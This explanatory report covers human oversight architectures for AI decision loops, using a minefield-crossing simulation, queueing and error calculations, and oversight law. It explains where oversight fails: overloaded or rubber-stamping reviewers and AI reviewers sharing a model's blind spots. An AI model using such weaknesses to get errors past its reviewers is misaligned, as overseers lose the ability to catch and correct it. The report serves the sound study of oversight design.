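# Where the human sits in an AI-assisted decision loop, and what this does to speed and risk

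## The decision loop and the places where a human can enter it

A decision loop is the repeated cycle in which a system senses its surroundings, classifies what it sensed, chooses an action, acts and observes the result. In an AI-assisted loop, software does some of these tasks, and a person does others, checks the software's work or stands ready to step in. Radiologists who read scans with software, drivers of partly automated cars, air-defence crews, and programmers who let a software agent edit their code all work in such loops. Where the person sits in the loop affects how fast the system works and how often something goes wrong. Rearranging the same person and AI can make the system faster but more error-prone, or slower but more reliable, and some arrangements are both slow and error-prone.

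Aditya Singh and Zoe Szajnfarber, systems engineers at George Washington University, have developed a vocabulary for this choice and a simulation to test it. *Designing Human-AI Architectural Robustness to Inherently Brittle AI* (Singh and Szajnfarber, 2026) defines a "human-AI architecture" as the allocation of tasks between humans and AI together with the relationship between them. This report uses the plainer word "arrangement." The human's position in an arrangement is the step of the loop and the moment at which the human can affect the outcome.

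### A vehicle on a mined road

*A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* (Singh and Szajnfarber, 2025) describes a simulation in which an unmanned ground vehicle crosses a network of roads, some of which may hold a mine. A drone flies ahead and films the next road. A person or an AI studies the footage and labels the road "clear" or "not clear". If the label is "not clear", a person or an AI picks a different road. The vehicle then drives toward the next junction. If it meets a mine on the way, the mine does not destroy it, but removing the mine takes time. Afterward, the drone takes off again.

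A designer can put a person at any of these steps. During the scan, the person might choose where the drone scans. At classification, the person might label all the roads, only those on terrain where the AI does badly, or only those the AI classifies with low confidence. To choose a road, the person might pick from a list, or accept or refuse a single proposal. During the drive, the person might have a stop button.

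People can also intervene at different times. Before the vehicle moves, a person can agree to the route. While it is moving, they can order a halt or tell it to drive more cautiously for the rest of the trip. Afterwards, they can go through the log and correct the AI's mistakes, which may improve later crossings but comes too late for that one. People can also set limits before the vehicle leaves, such as a rule that it must never enter woodland. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call this "anticipatory" control, and they count it as human involvement in the running system only if people can revise the limits after seeing how the system behaves.

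### Speed, risk and the ways of being wrong

Comparing arrangements takes at least two measures. Speed is the time the system needs to finish its task. For the vehicle this is the traversal time, the minutes from start to destination, including delays from any mines it meets. Risk, in the sense that Singh and Szajnfarber use, is the number of harmful events, which for the vehicle means the number of mines it meets. (Engineers often use "risk" for probability multiplied by severity. Here every mine counts the same.)

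One arrangement dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. If it is better on one and worse on the other, it only trades speed against risk. A small early version of the minefield contains both cases. Singh and Szajnfarber, in *Understanding the Tradeoffs of Human-AI System Architecting*, let the AI analyse a road in one minute and gave a human expert thirty. They report these averages:

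| Who classifies | Average time | Average mines hit |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 75.6 min | 0.26 |
| AI, with a human who can redo doubtful roads | 101.8 min | 0.0 |
| Humans alone | 212 min | 0.0 |

The combination is better than humans alone because it is much faster and hits no more mines. A chart in the same presentation gives 137 minutes for humans alone, which doesn't change the ranking. Compared with AI alone, the combination takes about 26 more minutes per crossing and hits about 0.25 fewer mines, or roughly 100 extra minutes per mine avoided. Whether avoiding a mine is worth the extra time depends on what a mine does to the people behind the vehicle, and simulation can't settle that. The map had only a handful of junctions and the simulated experts never drove anyone into a mine, so the figures are more useful as an illustration of the two definitions than as a forecast.

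Both measures depend on the errors of whoever classifies. A *miss* is a dangerous case judged safe, such as when the footage shows smooth sand and is labelled "clear", but there is a mine underneath. A *false alarm* is a safe case judged dangerous, such as when a rusty pipe at the roadside looks like a mine and the vehicle takes a detour around a harmless road. In this loop, a miss means that the vehicle encounters a mine and loses the time needed to remove it. A false alarm only adds time, unless the detour leads over a mined road.

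Classifiers can also report their *confidence*, the stated probability of being right, as in "clear, 80 percent". *Calibration* is how well that number matches the actual rate of being right. If an AI labels a hundred roads "clear, 80 percent" and eighty of them are clear, it is well calibrated at that level. If only sixty are clear, it is overconfident. Calibration matters because many arrangements use confidence to decide which cases a person sees. If every label below 75 percent goes to a human expert, the overconfident AI's hundred roads all pass without review, although forty of them hold mines. The share of cases that reach the human is the *human review rate*, which is zero for these hundred roads. In their 2026 simulation, Singh and Szajnfarber gave both the human and the AI perfect calibration, but they warn that real AI models are often wrong with high confidence.

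People have a matching weakness called *automation bias*, the habit of accepting an automated judgement without enough checking. An operator who has agreed with fifty correct labels in a row may agree with the fifty-first without opening the footage, so that label goes unchecked even though a human is still in the loop.

### Sorting arrangements by questions

Much of the writing on this subject classifies systems by whether the human is "in", "on" or "over" the loop, but writers use these terms inconsistently. *Preposition Salad* (Singh and Szajnfarber, 2025) argues that this leaves readers unsure what kind of oversight or collaboration a writer means. For example, *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) uses "human-in-the-loop" for systems in which the AI makes the decision and people correct it, such as a video recommender that learns from complaints.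 It uses "AI-in-the-loop" for systems in which a person decides, such as software that reminds a physician of a patient's diabetes before she prescribes steroids for a knee injury. Missile engineers usually use "human in the loop" in nearly the opposite sense from that paper, to mean that nothing fires until a person agrees.

Singh and Szajnfarber propose a classification that replaces the prepositions with a series of questions. The first question is whose action is strictly necessary to complete the loop. If the loop needs both the human and the AI, the next question is what the human does. The human may carry out part of the task, as a member of a human-AI team, or may direct the AI. A human who directs the AI is an approver if they see one plan and a selector if they see several.

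If the human or the AI can complete the loop alone, that party is the primary actor, and either party may initiate the other's involvement. For example, when an AI drives a vehicle, it may call the human, or the human may decide when to step in. Direct control means doing the task or working the vehicle's controls, while indirect control means supplying information, giving a warning or changing a setting. Humans who oversee an AI also differ in when they can act. A human with direct control may have a *veto*, the power to stop an announced action within a time window; the action proceeds if the human doesn't object. Or the human may watch the AI operate and intervene at any point. A human with indirect control may change the AI's behaviour while it runs, for instance by switching it from bold to cautious after it has met a mine (Singh and Szajnfarber call this "executive command"), or may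 give feedback afterwards.

Singh's thesis, *Why Architectures that Ignore Humans Fail to Satisfy Policy Objectives*, groups the ways a human and an AI can share a decision into three families. In *oversight*, one party does the work and the other chooses when to intervene. In *delegation*, the party doing the work must hand something over before the other may act. In *teaming*, both must act, and the division of work may be fixed in advance or change as they go. The human and the AI can take either role in oversight and delegation, so an AI can oversee a human.

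Approval is hard to classify in this scheme. The thesis counts it as a strict form of oversight, while the 2025 version groups it with the arrangements in which both parties must act. Both classifications make sense, because an approver usually does little of the work, but the work cannot go ahead without approval.

With the questions in hand, the prepositions translate fairly easily:

| Term | The AI does the main work | The human does the main work |
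|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Neither party is the main one: the loop stops unless both contribute | The same |
| On the loop | The human watches and can halt or steer the vehicle | The AI watches and can work the controls |
| Over the loop | The human changes settings or gives feedback | The AI warns or advises |
| Along the loop | The AI passes a doubtful road to the human, who judges it | The human passes part of the task to the AI |
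| Under the loop | The AI asks the human for information and carries on | The human asks the AI for information and carries on |

Other writers define the human's position slightly differently. *Principles into Practice*, a guide to military AI, uses "over the loop" for strategic oversight without fine control, and adds "beside the loop" for a human and an AI working in partnership.

A few everyday terms fit this scheme. *Approval* means the AI proposes an action and nothing happens until the human agrees. *Supervision* means the AI acts without waiting while a human watches and may intervene. *Takeover* is the strongest intervention, where the human takes direct control of a running system. A *hand-over* passes a single case from the party doing the task, human or AI, to the other. *Remote assistance* is related to the hand-over. A distant human answers a vehicle's request for help while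 the vehicle keeps control of its own motion.

### One car, several arrangements

Designers can choose among several architectures for the same function, a point Singh and Szajnfarber make using driver aids like the ones described here. With a lane departure warning, the driver steers and the car only beeps when it drifts, so the AI is over the loop. With lane keeping, the driver still steers but the car can turn the wheel back by itself, which puts the AI on the loop. In an autonomous driving mode, the car steers and the driver monitors, so the human is on the loop. Emergency braking also puts the AI on the loop, since the car takes control from a driver who has not reacted. Adaptive cruise control works by delegation, because it holds the speed only after the driver has switched it on.

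One driver can hold several of these positions at once. Baum and Laux describe a car that needs the driver to confirm each lane change, chooses its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes by itself in an emergency. The driver has no time to intervene during the braking, so a human can influence it only beforehand, through settings such as the distance at which the brakes engage. The term "human-in-the-loop" fits only the lane changes. Any claim about a human's position therefore has to specify which decision it refers to and how much time the human has for it.

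### Levels, stages and what happens when nobody answers

In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank set out ten levels of automation in their work on remotely operated undersea vehicles. At the lowest level the human does everything, and at the highest the computer decides and acts without regard to the human. As the levels rise in between, the computer goes from offering options to recommending one, and then to carrying it out with the human's approval. At higher levels still, it acts on its own and reports afterwards, or only if asked.

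Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens refined the idea in 2000 by dividing the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. A system can have a different level of automation at each stage. In the minefield example, the drone's scan acquires information, classification analyses it, the choice of road is the decision and the drive is the action. A designer might automate the scan completely but have a human choose the road from a list of options.

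A scale from "all human" to "all computer" has no obvious place for emergency braking, in which a computer oversees a human. Baum and Laux object instead that the human's causal role changes completely between two adjacent levels. At level 5 the computer acts "if the human approves", so the human is a gate, and no action can occur without their contribution. At level 6 the computer gives the human "a restricted time to veto before automatic execution", so the human is a switch, able to redirect a process that otherwise runs on its own.

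If the operator's radio fails under approval, the vehicle waits at the junction, losing time but hitting no mine. Under a veto, the vehicle drives on when the window runs out, even if the AI has made a mistake. An absent, busy or distracted human therefore causes delay under approval and lets errors through unchecked under a veto, even if the screen, the operator and the AI are the same in both.

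Singh and Szajnfarber (2023), drawing on the work of the US Army psychologist John Hawley, describe two modes of the US Patriot air-defence system. In semi-automatic mode the system fires only if the operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless the operator overrides it.

A gate can still be a poor check. Under Baum and Laux's definition, a compulsory signature is a gate even if the person signs everything. They distinguish being in the causal position from being able to use it, which takes information, authority and competence.

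### Rules that require a human, and a warning about them

Lawmakers have mostly required human control without specifying whether a person must approve each action or only be able to stop the system. For high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission's *Article 14*, in the consolidated text of July 2026, requires that overseers be able to monitor the system, disregard or reverse its output and bring it to a safe halt, and that they stay aware of automation bias. An approver, a supervisor or a person with a veto could each meet that description. The article specifies where the human must act only for remote biometric identification, where at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exemptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act after technical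 standards arrived late, and the *Article 14* entry in the AI Act Documents collection now lists starting dates of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I. In the United States, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires weapon designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but that wording doesn't specify at what step or moment a person must exercise it. The directive exempts unarmed platforms, so it would not cover an unarmed mine-crossing vehicle. It was last updated in January 2023, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) noted in March, but a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered a new update. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) fears this update could curtail the ability of commanders and operators to exercise that judgement.

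Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue in *Humans in the Loop* that rules of this kind often make the mistake of ignoring problems that arise only when a human and a machine are combined. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after the old engineering habit of listing what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". A policymaker who worries that an algorithm lacks some human ability adds a person to the process and expects the system to have the strengths of both. Suppose the AI misses mines in woodland and a regulator responds by requiring a human approver. If the approver sees the same poor footage, with the AI's label already on it, they may miss most of the same mines, and every road will take longer to check.

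Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to specify what the person in a loop is for, and do not argue for removing people. The person may be there to correct errors, carry responsibility, protect the dignity of whoever the decision affects, or add friction by deliberately slowing the process. Someone in a friction role who slows the system is doing the job, although the delay would look like a failure in a table of traversal times. Where the purpose is to reduce errors, they advise regulating the combined system instead of the mere presence of a human. Singh and Szajnfarber's minefield work gives some support to this advice, because the results of mixed arrangements did not simply fall between those of the all-human and all-AI versions.

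## How a human's position adds delay and removes or adds error

Combining a human and an AI can give better or worse results than both the human alone and the AI alone, because time and error combine in different ways. The human's time is added to the AI's, while their chances of error may multiply, average out or accumulate, depending on whose verdict counts. The short calculations that follow illustrate this with the times Singh and Szajnfarber gave for their early minefield, where the AI takes one minute to classify a road and a human expert takes thirty.

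### Time per decision

Suppose the AI classifies every road and a human then repeats the work on some of them. In that case:

mean decision time = AI time + review rate × human time

Reviewing every road takes 1 + 30 = 31 minutes per road, one minute longer than a human takes without AI. Reviewing a fifth of them takes an average of 1 + 0.2 × 30 = 7 minutes per road. At that rate, an instant AI would save only one minute per road, while lowering the review rate from 20 to 10 percent would save three.

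An approver adds a further delay because they have to review each proposal before deciding whether to redo it. Singh and Szajnfarber allowed five minutes for this review, after which the human redid the analysis wherever the AI's confidence was no better than chance. If every road needs its own review, redoing a fifth of the roads takes the average time to 12 minutes per road. If the approver never redoes anything, the average is still six minutes, compared with one minute for the AI alone.

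### Waiting for the human

These sums assume that the human is free when the AI's label arrives. Someone who serves several vehicles, as remote operators of driverless cars do, may be busy with another one. Let *utilisation* be the share of the time that the human is occupied. In the simplest model of a queue with one server:

mean time to an answer = service time ÷ (1 − utilisation)

A 30-minute review takes 60 minutes, including the wait, when the human is at 50 percent utilisation, and 300 minutes at 90 percent. These figures assume that requests arrive at random and that the human takes them in order. Queues form even though the human can keep up on average, because the human can't use an idle hour in the morning to review four requests that arrive together in the afternoon.

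Utilisation rises with the review rate, so a small increase in that rate can cause a large delay. Suppose an AI classifies five roads an hour for a group of vehicles, and one expert can review two an hour. At a review rate of 20 percent, the expert gets one road an hour and is busy half the time, so the mean decision time over all roads is 1 + 0.2 × 60 = 13 minutes. At 36 percent, the expert is busy 90 percent of the time, and the mean is 1 + 0.36 × 300 = 109 minutes. At 40 percent, the expert has no spare time and the queue grows without limit.

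According to *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output, the number of outputs times the review time for each must not exceed the reviewers' available time. Chat applications with millions of users far exceed this limit, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites them as a case where a human in the loop is impractical. When AI agents' reviewers are overloaded, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends slowing the system down, pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers. If an organisation does none of these, its reviewers have to spend less time on each case. *Flow-by-Flow* cites evidence from patent offices, where promotion reduces the hours an examiner has for each application. Promoted examiners search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less valid on average.

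The spread of review times matters as well as their mean. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general formula for the wait before a human starts on a task:

mean wait = utilisation ÷ (1 − utilisation) × (1 + c²) ÷ 2 × service time

Here c² is the variance of the service time divided by the square of its mean. When c² = 1, the formula gives the same wait as the simpler one. If every review took exactly 30 minutes, c² would be zero, and the wait at 90 percent utilisation would fall from 270 minutes to 135.

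AI assistance can raise c². Most AI drafts need only a quick check, but an error that the check misses may need a long repair later. In Bartolucci and Vivo's example, a task takes a person about 60 minutes by hand, with little variation. With AI it takes 30 minutes of checking and has a 15 percent chance of a later repair, for a mean of 51 minutes. If a task arrives every two hours on average, their formula gives a mean wait of 33 minutes by hand and 42 minutes with AI. The total time from arrival to completion is about 93 minutes either way, because the longer wait cancels the nine minutes that AI saves on the task. The wait is shorter with AI only when more than about three tasks arrive every four hours, a rate at which the manual team is close to overload.

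Delay can also cause error. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a reviewer checks a draft only if its apparent risk is above a threshold, which rises with the penalty for keeping other tasks waiting. When they made risky drafts more common, the queue lengthened and the threshold rose from about 11 percent to 33 percent, so the reviewer let more of them through unchecked. Skipping these checks is the best policy given the penalties in the model, but real reviewers may weigh delay and risk differently.

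### Whose "clear" counts

Suppose the AI misses 30 percent of mines and the human misses 20 percent, and each has a false-alarm rate equal to its miss rate. These figures come from the midpoints of the accuracy ranges that *Designing Human-AI Architectural Robustness to Inherently Brittle AI* gives for grassy terrain.

If the human's verdict replaces the AI's on the roads that the human reviews, the overall miss rate is a weighted average of the two miss rates. Reviewing a random fifth of roads gives a miss rate of 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 20 = 28 percent, which is only slightly better than the AI's 30 percent and adds six minutes per road. Reviewing the roads where the AI is most likely to be wrong would lower the miss rate further, which is why many arrangements use a confidence threshold.

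Now suppose the vehicle may enter a road only if both judges say "clear", which engineers call checking in series. The vehicle then enters a mined road only if both judges miss the mine, which happens with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 6 percent if their errors are independent. But a single false alarm closes a harmless road, so the false-alarm rate rises to 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 44 percent. If one "clear" is enough (checking in parallel), the miss rate is 44 percent and the false-alarm rate is 6 percent.

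The rule also affects the time. In series, the human can ignore any road that the AI has already called "not clear". In parallel, the human can ignore any road that the AI has called "clear". If a quarter of the roads hold mines, the AI calls 60 percent of roads clear, which gives these results:

| Rule | Misses | False alarms | Minutes per road |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 30% | 30% | 1 |
| Human alone | 20% | 20% | 30 |
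| Both must say "clear" | 6% | 44% | 19 |
| Either may say "clear" | 44% | 6% | 13 |
| AI and human, with a second human if they disagree | 13.6% | 13.6% | 42.4 |

Of a hundred roads, the AI alone would pass 60 as clear, and seven or eight of them would hold mines. Checking in series would pass about 44, and one or two of them would hold mines. The vehicle would have fewer roads to choose from, but they would be much safer.

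*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) analyses this trade-off in organisations whose members sometimes accept bad projects and sometimes reject good ones. In a "hierarchy", a project needs approval at each level, so the checks run in series. In a "polyarchy", any one unit can go ahead with a project, so the checks run in parallel. Hierarchies accept fewer bad projects than polyarchies but reject more good ones, even when the people in both are equally able.

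The arrangement in the last row of the table reduces both kinds of error below the human's 20 percent, but takes the most time. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, treat this as a problem of finding the right size, in which better decisions have to justify the cost of more evaluation. In theory, adding judges can reduce error much further. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations*, compares the problem to a theorem by Moore and Shannon, under which unreliable components, suitably arranged, can form a completely reliable system. Sah notes that this takes an infinite number of components, and so an infinite cost.

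When the AI finds errors and a human corrects them, an error is removed only if both steps succeed. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this arrangement for SNAP, the US food-assistance programme. In the standard case, the AI flags 80 percent of detectable errors and reviewers correct 80 percent of those, which removes 64 percent of detectable errors. Reducing either figure to 60 percent lowers the share removed to 48 percent. With either reduction, 17 jurisdictions reached the target error rate when humans reviewed only the AI's flags. Reviewing unflagged cases can catch errors the AI misses, and when humans also reviewed some of these, 25 jurisdictions reached the target with the weaker AI and 24 with the weaker reviewers.

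### When the judges share mistakes

The 6 percent figure is correct only if the human is no more likely to miss a mine that the AI missed than any other mine. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) associates this assumption with an idealised setting in which neither party has seen the other's output. An approver has usually seen the AI's output. If the human accepts half of the AI's verdicts without checking them, only the AI checks half of the mines, and both check the other half. The pair then misses 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 6 = 18 percent of mines, barely better than the human alone. If the human accepts more than about 58 percent of verdicts unchecked, the pair misses more mines than the human would alone.

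A designer can't measure this fraction from an approval log, because careful and careless approvals look the same there. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests planting known errors among the cases awaiting approval. If reviewers catch fewer of these errors under a normal workload than when given plenty of time, the difference shows how much the workload has weakened the check.

Hiding the AI's label doesn't make the errors independent either, because some cases are hard for everyone. Suppose a tenth of the mines are invisible in the footage and the judges' other misses are independent. If their individual miss rates are still 30 and 20 percent, about 12 percent of the mines get past both of them, twice the 6 percent expected if all their misses were independent. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) points to a real example in breast screening, where lesions that radiologists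 find difficult also tend to be difficult for AI.

Using another AI as the second judge may increase the overlap. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that when one model writes code and a related model reviews it, the two together miss nearly as many errors as either would alone, because their shared training gives them the same blind spots.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured how much human and AI errors overlapped on 3,957 questions, including whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe and whether a model was being deceptive. They counted the most common answer among three raters as the human answer, which was right 62.5 percent of the time, compared with 65.3 percent for Anthropic's Sonnet model. Both were wrong on 22 percent of questions, compared with the 13 percent expected if their errors were independent. But errors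 overlapped less between humans and a model (a correlation of 0.41) than between Sonnet and Google's Gemini (0.60), so a person was still a more useful second judge than another model.

The raters were less useful for correcting AI errors when they had AI assistance. Without help, they were right on 36.7 percent of the questions that Sonnet got wrong. When they chose from a list of Sonnet's candidate answers, this fell to 20.6 percent, although their overall accuracy barely changed. When Gemini instead broke the task into parts and filled in most of the answers, the raters' overall accuracy rose to 64.5 percent, but they corrected Gemini's errors much less often. Someone who measured only the raters' overall accuracy would have counted this as an improvement. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison does not establish that the assistance caused the change.

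Shared errors do further damage when people treat agreement with the AI as confirmation. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who estimates a quantity by combining her own evidence with the AI's as if the two were independent. Her expected loss is 1/T + 2λτ/T², where τ is the precision of the AI's evidence, T is the total precision of her prior belief and both pieces of evidence, and λ measures how far the evidence overlaps. If her prior, her evidence and the AI's evidence each have a precision of 1, her loss is 0.50 without the AI. With the AI, it is 0.33 with no overlap (λ = 0) and 0.56 with complete overlap (λ = 1). At these precisions, she does worse with the AI than without it once λ passes 0.75, because she counts the same mistake twice and becomes more confident in it.

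### The price of an avoided mine

The sums for time and error can be combined into a price. Replacing the AI with a human costs 29 more minutes per road. If a quarter of roads hold mines and the human is 10 percentage points more accurate, the change avoids 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.025 hits per road. In the 2026 minefield simulation a hit costs 60 minutes of clearance, so the human saves 1.5 minutes of clearance for 29 minutes of analysis. Replacing the AI is worthwhile only if avoiding a hit is worth at least

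29 ÷ 0.025 = 1,160 minutes,

or a little over 19 hours. On speed alone the human loses badly, so the case for the human rests on the danger to the people behind the vehicle.

The delay for each additional mine avoided depends heavily on the terrain. Using the midpoints of the simulation's accuracy ranges, it is 928 minutes on rocky ground, 2,320 in woodland and 4,640 in swamp, where the human is only slightly more accurate than the AI. On sand the AI is more accurate, so using the human would add delay and avoid fewer mines.

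How the human is used matters just as much. Requiring both judges to say "clear" takes 18 more minutes per road than using the AI alone and avoids 0.06 hits, or 300 minutes per hit avoided. If the human skips half of the reviews, the added time and the number of hits avoided both halve, so the ratio stays at 300. If the human spends the full time but goes along with the AI on half the roads, the ratio doubles to 600. The early minefield's figure of about 100 minutes per mine avoided was for a human who redid only the doubtful roads. It rose to about 525 when humans classified everything.

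These figures for delay per avoided hit assume that the vehicle drives down every road labelled "clear" and so meets every missed mine. A real route uses only some of those roads, so fewer hits would be avoided and the delay for each would be longer. The figures also ignore false alarms, which matter most for checking in series. If each false alarm added 20 minutes of driving, the 300 minutes would become 335. The actual delay could be much longer, because in the 2026 simulation a "not clear" label on the planned road leads to classification of every road at that junction, and a human would need half an hour for each.

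When the AI improves, the same human check takes more time for each hit it prevents. Suppose the AI's miss and false-alarm rates both fall from 30 percent to 3 percent, while the human performs as before. The human then reviews more roads labelled "clear" and finds far fewer mines among them, so in series the review time per avoided hit rises from 300 minutes to 3,675. This assumes that the human stays alert. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon showing that, as errors become rarer, reviewers spend their effort on outputs that are almost always right, and the pay needed to keep them checking properly rises sharply.

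### Human oversight as a safe harbour

Many organisations treat human oversight as a "safe harbour", a cautious compromise that limits the risks of full automation. Zanardelli (2025) tests this idea in *Navigating the safe harbor paradox in human-machine systems*, using an economic simulation of 86.4 million tasks. A firm gives each task to a human, a machine or a human-machine pair. The simulation draws a performance score between 0 and 1 for each party, converts it into output, and multiplies that by a profit margin. If performance is too poor, it subtracts the cost of an error.

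The margins are 0.4 to 0.6 for humans and 0.7 to 0.9 for machines. The pair's margin is only 0.1 to 0.5 because the firm pays for both. Zanardelli tries three ways of combining their skills. In the simplest, the pair's performance is the average of the two scores. With moderate "augmentation", it is that average multiplied by a factor between 1 and 2. With strong augmentation, it is the better of the two scores multiplied by a factor in the same range.

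On difficult tasks in the main experiment, pairs with augmentation earned more than the human or the machine alone. Pairs without it came last and lost money on average. In two further experiments with stronger machines, augmented pairs were also the best choice for difficult tasks when errors were expensive. Full automation tended to do best on easy and medium tasks. The pair's results varied less within a given scenario than those of the human or the machine. Zanardelli suggests this may be why firms regard pairing as safe, but a policy with steady results can still lose money.

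Much of this follows from the set-up. An average can't be higher than the better of two scores, and the pair's margin is always below the machine's, so a pair without augmentation starts well behind. The set-up also leaves out checks in series, where a human could block an error without improving the AI's work. Strong augmentation favors the pair because it starts from the better score on every task, as if the firm always knew whether to trust the human or the AI. Shi and colleagues tried to make that choice using the confidence of humans and models. Across 260 configurations, even the best rule for each one scored an average of 0.3 points below using the source that was better overall for every task.

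Zanardelli presents the model as a "computational thought experiment" on synthetic data. It shows that a human-machine pair can be the worst option under plausible costs, but not how often this happens in real firms.

### Human-in-the-loop as a computation

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses the theory of computation to describe the human's position. It treats the AI as an "oracle machine", a theoretical computer that can pause, send a question to an outside source and continue with the answer, and it treats the human as that source, the oracle. A question counts as a "real query" only if different answers could lead to different outputs, and stopping the machine doesn't count as an output.

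This gives three kinds of set-up, which Chiodo and colleagues illustrate with a route planner. In *trivial monitoring* the machine makes no real queries, so the human can only stop it or let it finish. For example, a driver might accept or ignore a single route. In *endpoint action* the machine makes one real query at the end, and the answer is the output. Here the driver might choose from a list of routes labelled "fastest" and "most fuel efficient". In *involved interaction* the machine may make any number of real queries and go on computing after each. The driver might say "I want to visit my sibling" and answer a series of questions, after which the planner might recommend the train.

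In the minefield example, the classification depends on what happens after a human refuses a road. If the mission ends, the human's role is trivial monitoring. If the vehicle looks for another road, the refusal changes the output and is a real query. "Trivial" describes only the computation. A human who can only stop the vehicle may still keep it from hitting a mine, and Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that such a gatekeeper could have a crucial safety role.

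The mathematics that Chiodo and colleagues borrow is well established. With the same oracle, a machine that can ask repeated questions can solve every problem that a machine with one final question can solve, and some others. They conclude that involved interaction has the greatest potential for safety and for keeping the AI in line with human values. The formalism can't support that conclusion on its own, because its oracle answers instantly and never tires. Five half-hour questions to an expert who is busy half the time would take about five hours. Chiodo and colleagues give another example of the gap between theory and practice. Twenty yes-or-no questions are computationally equivalent to one choice among 2²⁰ (over a million) options, but no person could manage that choice.

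They therefore add a list of ways in which these set-ups fail, grouped under the AI, the workflow, the interface, the human and outside circumstances such as bad laws. Several of these failures occurred together in the 2019 fire at Notre-Dame cathedral, although its alarm system didn't use AI. French fire alarms don't call the fire brigade automatically, to avoid false call-outs. At Notre-Dame, a person had to confirm the fire first, which is a series check. The alarm message didn't specify where the fire was. The employee on duty, on his third day in the job, sent a guard, who climbed to the attic of the wrong building. More than 30 minutes had passed by the time the guard reached the right attic and someone called the brigade.

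In the fatal Uber test-car crash of 2018, the car predicted a collision 1.5 seconds before impact but warned the driver only 0.2 seconds before, which is roughly human reaction time. The driver had been looking down, but even an attentive driver who relied on the warning would have had no time to act on it.

Chiodo and colleagues also claim an "unavoidable trade-off" between responsibility and explainability. They argue that the more often human and AI respond to each other, the harder it is to trace which of them caused a bad result. Their argument is informal, not a mathematical proof. It equates predicting what a computation will do with explaining what it has done, which looks doubtful because a long exchange may be impossible to predict and still leave a record from which an investigator can reconstruct the mistake. Chiodo and colleagues reply that even a full log may not show how much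 each human answer mattered, since every answer changes what the AI asks next.

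## The minefield simulation: one vehicle, many arrangements

The times and accuracies in these calculations come from a minefield simulation that began as an entry in a student competition. The Systems Engineering Research Center (SERC), a university network funded by the US Department of Defense, ran the competition for the department's research office and the US Army's Armaments Center. Seven university teams competed in three rounds between summer 2024 and spring 2025, according to SERC's *Research Highlight* (2025). Each team had to find troops a safe route through the minefield using a drone and a ground vehicle, with an AI model and a human expert, both fallible, to detect mines.

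The teams had to use both detectors as the organisers supplied them and could not retrain the AI. SERC's *Trusted Artificial Intelligence Challenge for Armaments Systems Engineering* (2024) describes the aim as trustworthy behaviour through better engineering methods, "not through improved AI models". A team could do better only by using the detectors well, for instance by choosing where the drone looked or which detector judged which road. The team from George Washington University compared ways of combining the human and the AI. Purdue University's team later extended this work, according to a summary of the results in Saliba's *Trusted Artificial Intelligence Challenge for Systems Engineering* (2025).

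### One crossing, step by step

The version that Singh and Szajnfarber published in June 2026 puts the vehicle on a square grid of junctions. Roads join neighbouring junctions, including diagonal neighbours. A straight road takes 20 minutes to drive and a diagonal takes 28.28. Some share of the roads, often a quarter, hold a mine. Each cycle runs as follows:

1. The software plans an "optimistic path", which is the shortest route to the destination if no road held a mine.
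2. The drone scans the next road on that path, which takes one minute.
3. The human, the AI or both label the road "clear" or "not clear" and give a confidence.
4. If the label is "clear", the vehicle takes the road. If it is "not clear", the drone scans every other road at the junction, the classifiers label them all, and a routing rule picks one.
5. If the vehicle meets a mine on the road, it spends 60 minutes removing it and then drives on.
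6. At the next junction, the software plans a new optimistic path.

The vehicle never turns back. Once it meets a mine, it has to remove the mine even if another road would now be quicker, as Singh explains in *Why Architectures that Ignore Humans Fail to Satisfy Policy Objectives*.

Step 4 makes a "not clear" label time-consuming. A junction inside the grid has eight roads, and six remain after leaving out the one the vehicle arrived by and the one already labelled. Scanning and classifying those six takes about 12 minutes if the AI does it, but would take more than three hours with a human who needs half an hour per road.

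### A relative of the Canadian Traveller Problem

The vehicle's task resembles the Canadian Traveller Problem, which the computer scientists Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis introduced in 1989. A driver has a map that shows the length of every road, but snow may have blocked some of them, and the driver finds out whether a road is open only on reaching one end of it. Because any fixed route might be blocked, the driver needs a policy, a rule for what to do at each junction given what the driver has learned so far. The best policy is the one with the shortest expected trip. *Theoretical and Experimental Analysis of the Canadian Traveler Problem* (2017) cites a proof that finding it is "#P-hard", which means it is at least as hard as every problem in #P, a class of counting problems.

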